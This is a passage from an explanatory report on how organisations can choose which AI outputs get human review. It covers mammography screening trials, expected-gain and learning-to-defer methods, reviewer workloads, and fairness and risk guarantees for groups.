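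The trial doesn't isolate the effect of triage either, because the software also helped radiologists read the scans. It marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more, and radiologists turned on these marks after their own first look. They could also see the risk scores, and were told to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. Part of MASAI's 29% gain in detection may have come from similar support, although the two programmes are too different to compare directly. The gain was about 20% in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that it may have grown as radiologists got used to working with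 the software.

The trial shows that most scans don't need a second radiologist, at least when the first has this kind of AI help. The result comes from one country, one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved consistently across age groups and breast densities. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing Interval Cancers* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts rose from 60% with double reading to 71.1% with AI support. That narrowed the gap between these women and the overall figure from 13.8 points to 9.4. Few women have extremely dense breasts, so the percentages probably rest on few cancers. AI-supported screening found more cancers in every ten-year age group, but from the age of 60 it also produced more false alarms.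 The MASAI trial did not record race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics don't routinely collect them for privacy reasons. Up to 35% of the women it aimed to reach have an immigrant background, and its data cannot show whether they benefited equally.

### UK studies by ethnicity, deprivation and density

Three UK studies looked at some of the groups that MASAI could not. They used past mammograms to model what would happen if AI replaced the second reader in some or all cases. Under this approach, extra human review goes mainly to scans on which the AI and the first reader disagree, rather than to the highest-risk scans.

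Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on 115,973 women from five screening services. Of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round, the AI caught 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. The researchers saw no systematic disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. But for two groups they could not show that the AI's sensitivity was at most 5 points worse than the reader's. It was 7 points better in one deprivation band, though with a very wide margin of error, and 4.8 points worse for women of mixed ethnicity. Only 21 of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer, so a single case changes sensitivity by almost 5 points.

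Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Few groups are close to that size. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied the same AI system with 50,000 women from two London centres and also found no notable differences between groups, but 25 of the 29 groups contained fewer than 300 cancers, even counting those that appeared up to 39 months later. On images from Siemens machines, the AI procedure's sensitivity was 5.7 points lower than that of two human readers, but that comparison involved only 35 cancers. The difference may still reflect a real weakness, because Siemens images made up only 0.9% of the AI's training data.

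*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, covering 306,839 mammograms. Some of its authors were from the company that developed the software. A second person read a scan only if the AI and the first reader disagreed or, in one version, also if both wanted to recall the woman. This cut reading work by about 40%. Detection stayed within the study's 5% margin in every group. In the version that saved the most work, detection fell from 9.9 to 9.6 cancers per 1,000 for White women and from 8.0 to 7.9 for all other women combined. Ethnicity data came from only one of the three centres, and the combined category could hide a problem in a smaller group. At 8 cancers per 1,000, the 12,282 mammograms of women of mixed or other ethnicity would include about 98 cancers, too few by Kelly and colleagues'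 standard. Detection rates also depend on how common cancer is in each group, so they don't show which group has more missed cancers.

Sending a reviewer the right case does not guarantee that the reviewer will correct it. Warren and colleagues also tested what people do with the cases they receive. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. The AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but only 8.8% remained flagged after the pairs decided. In all, the pairs dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, although in many of these the AI had marked the wrong spot. They also correctly dismissed about three-quarters of the AI's false alarms.

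Scores can also shift with equipment. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model. When the software ran alongside live screening at two services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, and the researchers had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. If the number of second readings were fixed, a shift like the one between the two models would move reviews towards women scanned on the newer machine, whether or not they were more likely to have a missed cancer.

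## Spending reviews where a person changes the result most

Reviewers don't always correct the wrong outputs they look at. Suppose a clerk has time to review one of two forms. The first has a 60% chance of a wrong address, but the handwriting is so smudged that the clerk probably couldn't read it either. The second has a 20% chance of a wrong postcode, which the clerk could look up in a minute. Ranking by confidence would put the address first, but reviewing the postcode is more likely to improve the result and takes less time, so ranking by expected gain puts it first.

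### Expected gain per minute

As before, p is the chance that an output is wrong, w the harm the error would do and t the minutes a review takes. If d is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, the expected gain per minute is p × d × w / t. If the clerk has a 10% chance of deciphering the address and would need five minutes, the gain is 0.6 × 0.1 / 5, or 0.012 corrections a minute. If the clerk almost always finds the right postcode, the gain there is close to 0.2. Park and colleagues rank answers by the same four factors.

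The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct output to an incorrect one. If they do so with probability s, each review also adds (1 − p) × s errors on average.

Because harm and cost vary, an organisation needs different confidence thresholds for different outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a threshold equivalent to Chow's for each field on a document. Suppose a check costs £2 and leaves a 1% chance that the field is wrong. If an error in an account number would cost £100, clerks should check any number that is less than 97% likely to be right. If an error in another field would cost £5, the threshold falls to 59%, and if the error would cost £2 or less, no check is worthwhile.

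### When the ranking is exact

Choosing reviews to fit a budget is a knapsack problem, which involves packing items of different weight and value into a bag with a weight limit so that their total value is as high as possible. Here the weight is the reviewer's time and the value is the expected gain. Starting with the reviews that have the highest gain per minute would always find the best plan if reviewers could do a fraction of a review for the same fraction of the gain. This method also finds the best plan when all reviews take equally long, or when the reviews at the top of the list exactly fill the budget.

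Always choosing the review with the highest gain per minute can waste time at the end of the budget. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes left. One review takes six minutes and removes 0.42 errors on average, and two others each take five minutes and remove 0.30. The six-minute review has the highest gain per minute, but it leaves four minutes, which is too little time for either of the others. Doing the two five-minute reviews instead would remove 0.60 errors on average.

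With a large budget, the waste hardly matters. The ranking falls short of the best plan by less than the gain from the first review that doesn't fit in the budget. If all errors do equal harm, that is at most one corrected error. Poor estimates of p and d are likely to reduce the gain far more. The method also assumes that gains add up, so it would undervalue a review that reveals a fault shared by hundreds of forms.

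### The running example in minutes

Suppose the budget in the running example is now 2,000 minutes a day. A review takes 2 minutes in group A and 6 in group B, perhaps because B's documents are longer. The figures are still invented, and every error does the same harm. The organisation knows only which group each output belongs to.

| Errors that reviewers fix in B | Corrections a minute in A | Corrections a minute in B | Corrections if A gets all 2,000 minutes | Corrections if B gets all 2,000 minutes |
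|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.020 | 0.033 | 40 | 67 |
| Half | 0.020 | 0.017 | 40 | 33 |

If reviewers fix every error they see, B comes first, despite the longer reviews. If they still fix all of A's errors but only half of B's, perhaps because few of them read the language well, A comes first. A ranking by chance of error would still put B first, because B's outputs are as likely to be wrong as before. The two groups tie when reviewers fix 60% of B's errors. Even if reviewers fix only half of B's errors, B comes first if its errors do more than 1.2 times as much harm as A's.

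Confidence scores change the plan because they let reviewers choose which outputs to check within each group. In the earlier version of the example, 600 of A's outputs and 400 of B's had a 40% chance of error. Ranking by confidence ranks these 1,000 outputs equally, but checking them all would now take 3,600 minutes. Ranking by gain per minute puts A's 600 first, which takes 1,200 minutes and leaves 800 minutes to check 133 of B's. Residual error is then 1.3% in A. In B, it is 14.7% if reviewers fix every error in the outputs they check and 17.3% if they fix half.

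### Learning to defer

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace learning to defer to a 2018 paper by Madras and others, who argued that people should handle the cases where they are much more accurate than the model, even if the model is less sure of other cases. Madras and others trained two neural networks together, one to make predictions and one to decide whether the model or a person handles each case. Training reduces a total loss made up of the model's errors on the cases it handles, the person's errors on the rest, and a fixed penalty for each case handed to the person.

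Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that when people can take at most a given share of the cases, the best division gives them those where the model's expected loss exceeds theirs by the most. If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about one scan and the doctor 25%, giving that scan to the doctor prevents 0.05 errors on average. If the chances for another scan are 12% and 2%, giving it to the doctor prevents 0.10, so the second scan has priority even though the model is less likely to be wrong about it. People never receive cases on which they would do worse than the model, even if they have time to spare. This rule agrees with the expected-gain formula when harm and review time are equal. If a reviewer never spoils a correct output, the difference between the two losses is p × d.

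In an early demonstration, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%, but the best division of cases between them cut the error rate to about 3.5%. On roughly 5% of the photographs, the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. The division also freed doctors' time, so several of them could grade each of the harder photographs.

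The results in this study depended heavily on the quality of the estimates. Raghu and colleagues trained one network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict disagreement among doctors, which they used to estimate the doctors' errors. Ranking cases by the difference between the two predictions worked better than ranking them by the algorithm's uncertainty alone. Even the simpler ranking beat the doctors alone and the algorithm alone. Ranking by the true difference in errors did much better than either method, but the researchers could calculate it only because a panel had established the correct answers.

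Such a rule also needs data that organisations rarely have. Leitão and colleagues object that the standard method requires a human decision on every training case, but fraud analysts see only the small share of purchases that are difficult for a model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that developers can train good rules with far fewer expert answers.

Training the model only on the cases it will keep creates another difficulty. Okati and colleagues repeatedly set aside the training cases where people have the largest advantage over the model, retrain the model on the rest, and decide again which cases go to people. This can make the whole system more accurate. But Leitão and colleagues warn that the model then becomes unreliable on the cases meant for people, so it can't be used to advise reviewers on those cases or to handle them when reviewers are away.

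### Several reviewers with limited time

If an organisation assigns each case separately to the most accurate reviewer, its best reviewer gets too many cases. Suppose a senior radiologist is right about 95% of hard scans and 99% of easy ones, and a junior colleague about 75% and 97%. The senior is better at both, so would be assigned every scan. With limited time, the senior should read the hard scans, where the advantage is 20 percentage points instead of 2.

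Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, handle this by assigning a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's fraud alerts. A model trained on past decisions, with only one analyst's decision needed per case, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each new case. A solver then looks for the assignments with the highest expected number of correct decisions, subject to each analyst's quota. The quotas can change daily without retraining, which matters when people work shifts or take leave.

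The researchers tested the method on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It did better than the alternatives in many scenarios and reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The simulated analysts' mistakes followed a formula the researchers chose, so the gain with real analysts could be quite different.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) describes a method that learns what each person or model is good at while assigning cases to them. The paper proves that the best assignment gives each person or model a "shadow price", a number subtracted from their expected accuracy on every case, and sends the case to whoever then has the highest score. For example, a senior radiologist might be 95% accurate on hard scans and 99% on easy ones, and a junior 75% and 97%. If the senior's shadow price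 is 10 points and the junior's is zero, the senior gets the hard scans (85 against 75) and the junior gets the easy ones (97 against 89). Raising the senior's shadow price sends them fewer scans, so it should be set at the level where their workload matches their capacity.

In practice nobody knows in advance how much to lower each reviewer's score to keep workloads on target, so the method keeps a running count for each reviewer. For someone who should take 10% of the cases, the count rises by 0.9 with each case they receive and falls by 0.1 with each case that goes elsewhere, though never below zero. A high count lowers the reviewer's score until others have taken their share. Wu and colleagues tested this on at least seven datasets, including one in which a person and an image classifier labelled noisy photographs. The method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same workloads.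 However, in the tests the method received the right answer straight after every decision, and most organisations never learn whether an unreviewed output was right.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, drop that assumption, so their system learns the right answer only for cases that an expert has reviewed. They also include the cost of waiting. Suppose reviewers finish one case an hour and each hour of waiting costs £1 per case. The total waiting cost is £55 for a backlog of 10 cases and £66 for 11, so sending the eleventh case for review adds £11. The best confidence threshold therefore depends on the backlog as well as the case. In their tests on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but mattered a great deal when they couldn't.

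The reviewers' skill may change too. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for clinicians who are available only on certain shifts and become less accurate as they tire.

### Errors that are easy to repair

Park and colleagues tested the expected-gain formula on their 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. They had inserted the errors themselves, so they knew the type of each one. One queue ranked answers by risk alone, and the other ranked them by the same risk score multiplied by the estimated harm and ease of repair. Each review counted equally against the budget. The results below are for a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews.

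| Share of the 360 wrong answers | Ranked by risk | Ranked by expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Still exposed to users after repair | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The two queues contained almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the most that 144 reviews can cover. But reviewers could use the available evidence to correct about 43 of the errors in the risk queue and about 102 in the expected-gain queue. Counting only the errors in each queue would make the two look equally good.

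The improvement came from favouring types of error that reviewers can repair. Reviewers can replace a wrong number with the right one from a table, so Park and colleagues gave altered numbers a repair score of 1. They gave "scope distortions", answers that apply a finding too widely, a score of 0.09. Even when scope distortions were counted as twice as harmful, an answer certain to contain one ranked below an answer with a 19% chance of an altered number. In a breakdown of one run, the expected-gain queue left out 4 of the 60 altered numbers and all 60 scope distortions. It left 66.8% of the harm-weighted wrongness unreviewed, against 54.9% for the risk queue.

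Park and colleagues set the repair scores by hand and used rules to decide which errors counted as repairable once reviewed, without measuring whether people could repair them. The rules counted no scope distortion as repairable, although a knowledgeable reviewer might well correct one. When the researchers raised the evidence and clarity scores behind the repair scores by 0.2, the formula lost its advantage, leaving 88.8% of errors exposed compared with 88.1% for the risk queue. The test shows that the formula can help a great deal when its inputs are right, but a team that guesses how repairable each type of error is might do no better than ranking by risk.

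### Checks on who receives a scarce resource

Some AI systems rank people or places for limited help, such as cash grants or medical treatment. A human review then matters only if it changes who gets help. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, prove that the best cases to review are those around the cut-off, the score at which help would run out if nobody reviewed any cases. The highest-scoring cases should get help without a review.

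Suppose an agency has 300 grants for 1,000 applicants, and a model estimates each applicant's chance of being eligible. The estimates are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Without checks, the agency gives grants to everyone above 70%, and about 255 of the 300 go to eligible people. If it can check 200 applicants, the best plan is to give grants to the 150 above 85% without checking them and check the 200 between 65% and 85%. About 150 of those checked turn out to be eligible and get the remaining grants, so about 289 grants go to eligible people. Checking the 200 applicants with the highest scores instead would bring the total to about 269, because most of those checks confirm what the agency already expected. Checking the 200 with the lowest scores would bring it to about 261, because few of them are eligible.

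Ranking applicants by uncertainty alone would waste checks on those with scores near 50%, for whom the model's predictions are least certain. The best plan checks none of them, because they would not have received a grant anyway and a check on someone just below the cut-off is more likely to find an eligible person.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the method on records where the truth was already known. One set covered a Colombian municipality where about 10% of areas contained landmines or other explosives. When the number of checks equalled the number of areas that demining teams could clear, the share of cleared areas that were contaminated rose from 39% to 70%. In US census data, the share of places in a hypothetical programme that went to people on low incomes rose from 65% to 80%. Random checks improved the results by only 4 or 5 percentage points, though with a weaker prediction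 model. These results all assume that a check always reveals the truth.

Their rule sets a line at 1 minus (the cost of a check divided by the cost of the help). If the agency has enough money to help everyone whose chance of need is above the line, it should help them without a check. For a £1,000 grant and a £50 check, the line is 95%. A check that costs as much as the grant is never worth doing.

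### Groups that are expensive to help

Ranking by expected gain can leave a group with no reviews if its errors are slow or difficult to fix. In the running example without confidence scores, suppose reviewers fix only half of B's errors. Reviewing A's outputs then has the higher gain per minute, so reviewers would check all 9,000 of them before any of B's. That would take 18,000 minutes a day, nine times the present budget, and would leave A with no errors while B's error rate was still 20%. The people in B would get no reviews because the organisation had hired few reviewers who could help them. This could persist, because an organisation that never reviews B's outputs won't notice if its reviewers have become better at fixing them.

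Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show that a person advised by a model is more likely to outperform both the person alone and the model alone when error rates vary widely between kinds of case. They also prove that when this happens, at least one group fares worse than it would with people alone, because people follow some of the model's advice even where their own judgement is better. A rule that always chose the better of the two would avoid this, but they consider such a rule unrealistic. Reviewing finished outputs is different because a group that gets no reviews is no worse off than before, though it can still object that the organisation spent the whole budget on others.

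Defenders of the expected-gain rule can reply that the organisation should reduce the time it takes to correct an error in B. If better tools cut a review in B from 6 minutes to 4, reviewers who fix half the errors would make 0.025 corrections a minute there, and B would come first again. Hiring reviewers who can fix all of B's errors would also put B first, and 2,000 minutes would then yield 67 corrections a day instead of 40. The value of hiring them is the extra 27 corrections a day. An organisation that wants to protect B in the meantime needs a separate guarantee for each group, because the formula doesn't provide one.

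*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates how cheaper checks could reduce payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. From October 2027, states where payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the cost of the benefits. States can reduce errors by having a second staff member check cases before the money goes out. The simulation uses real records of errors from 2024, but the review times and success rates are assumptions. In an ordinary check, a reviewer spends 10 minutes on one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of fixing any errors there. When AI software flags a specific discrepancy, there is an 80% chance that the error is real. The reviewer then spends 5 minutes on the check and has an 80% chance of fixing a real error.

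On these assumptions, checking a flag fixes 0.128 errors a minute, while an ordinary check fixes only 0.05 a minute even when the case is certain to contain an error. Of the 27 states (counting Washington, DC) that started at or above 6%, 25 could get below it by ranking cases by risk alone, and 26 could by combining the two methods, checking flags first and then the riskiest unflagged cases. Where both plans worked, ranking by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much. The combined plan remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that AI can find these errors as reliably as the plan assumes.

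Even in the simulation, the savings don't extend to every kind of error. Software that compares documents can't flag wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Under the combined plan, reviewers who check a flag don't search the rest of the case, so they can miss such an error in a case they've already opened. This is one reason Washington, DC, stayed above the limit. It needed to remove about 57% of its payment errors by value, and the combined plan removed 55%.

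## Guaranteeing a standard for each group

An organisation can decide that no group should end up with a much higher error rate than the others, even if more outputs are wrong in total. A plan designed only to correct as many errors as possible may leave the same people with most of the errors every day, for reasons they can't influence, such as a shortage of training data in their language. The argument against a group standard is that an error does as much harm to a person in one group as in another, so if evening out the rates means correcting fewer errors, more people get a wrong result.

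### Forms of guarantee

The simplest guarantee is a minimum number of reviews for each group. With random checks in the running example, the plan that corrects the most errors gives all 1,000 reviews to B. A minimum of 100 reviews per group would move 100 of them to A and cut corrections from 200 to 184 a day. A minimum ensures that each group's cases get reviewed, but a group's error rate won't fall if reviewers can't fix its errors.

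Where the law permits, an organisation can also set a separate confidence threshold for each group. It might accept A's outputs without review at 80% confidence but require 95% for B. A higher threshold can make up for confidence scores that are too high for one group, or hold that group's outputs to a stricter standard.

Two other guarantees are equal error rates in every group after review and the lowest possible error rate in the worst group. To achieve the second, reviewers start with the group that has the highest error rate, continue until it is level with the next highest, and then bring both down together. The two goals often lead to the same plan, but equality isn't always possible. B needs 800 random reviews before its error rate falls to A's 4%, so an organisation with only 500 reviews a day can't equalise the rates. It can still minimise the worst group's error rate by giving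 all 500 to B, which brings B down to 10%. If equality were the only goal, 10% errors in both groups would also count as better than 4% in A and 5% in B, although the second result is better for everyone.

Minimising worst-group error also has a weakness. If reviewers can't fix the system's errors for one very small group, the rule still assigns them all to that group, and the other groups get no review.

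### When a guarantee costs corrections

With random checks, let b be the number of reviews for B, which leaves 1,000 − b for A. The groups have equal error rates after review when 0.2 × (1 − b/1,000) = 0.04 × (1 − (1,000 − b)/9,000). The solution is about 804 reviews for B and 196 for A. This leaves an error rate of 3.9% in each group and corrects about 169 errors, compared with 200 if B gets all the reviews.

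The most efficient plan gives B more review than equalising the groups' residual error rates would. This is because a random check is five times as likely to find an error in B, even after B's residual error falls below A's. Compared with that plan, equalising the rates lowers the worst group's error rate only from 4% to 3.9% and leaves 31 more errors a day.

The two goals conflict when a review in the worse-off group corrects fewer errors than a review in another group. Confidence scores can cause this. In the example with scores, 600 of A's outputs and 400 of B's each had a 40% chance of error. Once reviewers have checked those 400, B's remaining errors are hard to find because its other 600 outputs each had only a 6.7% chance of error.

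| Plan (invented figures) | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Errors corrected | Residual error in A | Residual error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks, all for B | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 4% | 0% |
| Random checks, equal error | 196 | 804 | 169 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Least confident first | 600 | 400 | 400 | 1.3% | 4% |
| Confidence scores, equal error | 360 | 640 | 320 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

To equalise the rates, the organisation has to move 240 reviews from A's doubtful outputs, which each have a 40% chance of error, to B's confident ones, which each have a 6.7% chance. That leaves 96 more errors in A and 16 fewer in B, or six extra errors for people in A for each one that people in B avoid.

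Slow or less effective reviews cause the same conflict. In the version with 2,000 minutes, where reviews in B are slow and fix only half of the errors, giving all the time to A corrects 7 more errors than giving it all to B. But minimising worst-group error still requires giving all the time to B, which only lowers B's error rate from 20% to 16.7%.

### The sufficiency condition

When a system answers only if its confidence is high, its average accuracy usually rises, but the answers it gives to one group can get worse. Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, give a condition that prevents this. Sufficiency means that once we know the features the model has extracted from an input, knowing the group as well tells us nothing more about the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, the condition is

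P(Y = 1 | Φ(x), D = a) = P(Y = 1 | Φ(x), D = b),

where Y is the right answer, Φ(x) stands for the features, and a and b are any two groups. For example, if X-rays with certain features show disease in 90% of women, they must also show it in 90% of men.

A model with such features can produce scores that are calibrated within each group. Bu and colleagues prove that raising the threshold on these scores never lowers any group's accuracy among the accepted outputs. This is because the accuracy of accepted outputs equals their average confidence when scores are calibrated, and a higher threshold removes the outputs with the lowest confidence.

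The condition guarantees that every group improves, but not that groups end up equal. The invented scores in the running example are calibrated in both groups, yet after people review the doubtful outputs, the rest are still wrong more than four times as often in B as in A. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) similarly notes that, for yes-or-no decisions, a single threshold that ignores group membership typically can't meet the standard fairness criteria, including sufficiency. The paper works out the best decisions that do meet sufficiency when scores are calibrated in each group and take a limited number of values.

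To train a model towards sufficiency, Bu and colleagues penalize any information about the right answer that group membership still provides. They train a separate classifier for each group on the shared features. For each example, they compare how well its own group's classifier predicts the answer with how well a randomly chosen group's classifier does. If the features are sufficient, the two classifiers predict equally well. Training alternates between updating the group classifiers and adjusting the features to shrink the difference between the classifiers' performance.

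They tested the method on four datasets and measured precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. The gap in the table is the area between the two groups' precision curves over all levels of coverage, so smaller is better. The accuracy score is the area under the overall accuracy-coverage curve, so larger is better.

| Task and groups | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, sufficiency | Accuracy score, ordinary training | Accuracy score, sufficiency |
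|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in census records, by sex | 0.220 | 0.021 | 0.931 | 0.887 |
| Hair colour in photographs, by gender | 0.094 | 0.013 | 0.852 | 0.975 |
| Toxic comments, by mention of Christianity | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.888 | 0.943 |
| Fluid around the lungs, by presence of a medical device | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.929 | 0.934 |

The gap narrowed on all four datasets, and overall accuracy fell only on the census data. The researchers had made that dataset unusually biased by removing all but 50 of the positive examples for one sex. Training the model to improve the worst group's accuracy before any review narrowed the gap less on three datasets and widened it on the X-rays.

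*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the idea to systems that predict a number, such as a patient's medical costs. It requires each group's average squared error to fall whenever the system answers fewer cases. Sufficiency guarantees this if the system predicts the average outcome for cases with the same features and measures uncertainty by the variance around that average. So does the weaker condition that cases with the same features have the same average outcome and variance in every group.

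On insurance records for about 1,000 people, an ordinary model's error rose for both men and women as it answered fewer cases, so using its uncertainty scores to choose cases for review was worse than choosing at random. When the model was trained towards the weaker condition, error tended to fall for both groups as it answered fewer cases. The gain was smaller when predicting crime rates in US communities. Averaged over all levels of coverage, training for sufficiency cut error by about 14% for communities where at least 20% of residents were Black, but their error was still more than six times that of other communities.

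### Deferral rules with group and budget constraints

The methods above set a standard for the system's own answers, but a deferral rule can set one for the final decisions, including those that people make. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, an early version of the paper on learning to defer, add a fairness penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the average of the gap between two groups' false positive rates and the gap between their false negative rates, multiplied by a number that determines how much fairness counts against accuracy. In a simpler version, each group has two thresholds. The model answers "no" below the lower one and "yes" above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between.

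Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants and patients. When the simulated decision-maker was strongly biased, the rule referred the two groups at different rates to offset the bias. In another test without the fairness penalty, they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's answers about younger defendants, and the rule then sent the decision-maker fewer younger defendants and more older ones. A standard for final results can therefore mean fewer reviews for a group that reviewers serve badly. The most accurate rules overall were also the most accurate for the worst-off of four subgroups, so fairness and accuracy did not conflict there. But the decision-makers were classifiers with information that a real judge would lack, such as whether a defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

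*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) writes the two requirements as exact constraints. People may receive at most a given share of the cases, and the final decisions must have the same error rate in every group. A solver then finds the best simple model and deferral rule together. In a test on 1,000 synthetic cases without group constraints, this method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and 7.5% for a perfect solution. It uses two yes-or-no variables for every training case, so it works only for problems of moderate size. The paper's main benchmark compares accuracy and coverage, so it gives little evidence of how well the equal-error constraint holds on new cases.

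In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) avoid the large search by starting from estimated probabilities, such as the chance that the person would be right about a case. They prove that the best rule scores each option and chooses the one with the highest score. The score is the option's expected accuracy minus an adjustment for each constraint. For a review budget, the adjustment is a fixed deduction for every referral. For a fairness constraint, it depends on the group and sometimes also on the case.

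The same reasoning explains the equal-error plan in the running example. The organisation can rank outputs by their chance of error, after multiplying that chance by six for B's outputs. B's doubtful outputs then score 2.4 and come first. A's doubtful outputs and B's confident ones tie at 0.4, so reviewers fill the remaining 600 places by picking 360 of A's and 240 of B's at random. Charusaie and Samadi's theory also uses random choice when options tie. They prove that without it, finding the best rule for a fixed budget can be computationally intractable.

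They also warn that a fair model and a fair reviewer can make unfair decisions together, because the result depends on which cases each one handles, so the organisation has to check the combined decisions. Their test on US census data used a simulated expert who was 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for others. The differences between groups stayed within the limits they had set, even on new cases. On records of criminal defendants with real human predictions, their method achieved smaller differences between groups than earlier methods, but wasn't necessarily more accurate when fairness wasn't a requirement.

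### Risk control for each group

Rules fitted to past data may fail on new cases. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) aim to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the answers the model gives in any group will be wrong. An organisation can choose other limits.

The method needs a sample of questions with known answers from each group. For each possible confidence threshold, it counts the errors among the answers that pass and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate. It then picks the most lenient threshold whose upper limit is at most 10%. Checking several groups makes it more likely that at least one will exceed 10% by chance, so the method divides the permitted 5% risk of failure among them, which gives each group 1% if there are five.

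A small group may have too few answers in the sample to show that its error rate is low. Even with no errors, it takes 29 answers to show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10%, and 44 to show it with 99% confidence. Salem and colleagues set a minimum of 30 examples per group. They give smaller groups the threshold of a broader category, so hard chemistry questions might get the threshold for all chemistry questions. The guarantee then covers all answers accepted under that threshold as a whole, so the small group's own error rate could still exceed 10%.

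The researchers tested three small language models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, which they divided into three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Questions answered, one threshold | Questions answered, group method | Trials over the 10% limit, one threshold | Trials over the 10% limit, group method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
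| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

A trial exceeds the limit if more than 10% of all answered questions are wrong. A single threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. After the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, Qwen exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with a single threshold and in none with separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels. Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence exaggerated the effect. When difficulty was defined by another model's confidence instead, the figures were 31% and 2%.

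Much of the group method's gain came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made the single threshold strict enough to answer as few questions as the group method, it protected the worst group about as well in five of six comparisons. But they needed the group method's results to know how strict to make it, so the group method is still useful for finding a safe level.

The guarantee uses more of the review budget. If people take every question the model declines, they would handle 52% of Qwen's questions instead of 15%. An organisation with a fixed budget may not have enough reviewers to meet the guarantee. On a harder set of questions, Qwen and Gemma had error rates above 56%, and under the guarantee they declined every question.

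A guarantee also no longer holds when the system changes. After the researchers asked Qwen to reason step by step, 20.3% of the answers that passed a single threshold set for the old prompt were wrong. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but Qwen then answered only 36% of questions.

Salem and colleagues warn that groups with high error rates will get fewer automatic answers, and advise organisations to monitor this. In the running example, suppose the limit is 5% errors among unreviewed outputs. Group A meets the limit without any review, because only 4% of its outputs are wrong. Group B's confident outputs exceed it, because 6.7% of them are wrong. Everyone in A therefore gets an automatic answer, while everyone in B has to wait for a reviewer. If no reviewer is available, people in B get no answer, although the system's recorded error rate for them is zero.

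### The case against choosing by group

Group membership is a crude guide to who needs a review. When reviewers check all of B's outputs in the running example, they find nothing wrong in 800 of their 1,000 reviews, and people in A with wrong outputs get no help.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that scores each candidate twice, once with their real details and once with sex, race and age group set to those of the advantaged groups. One rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score found 55% of the candidates harmed in this way. Choosing decisions to review by group found 6%, the same as choosing them at random.

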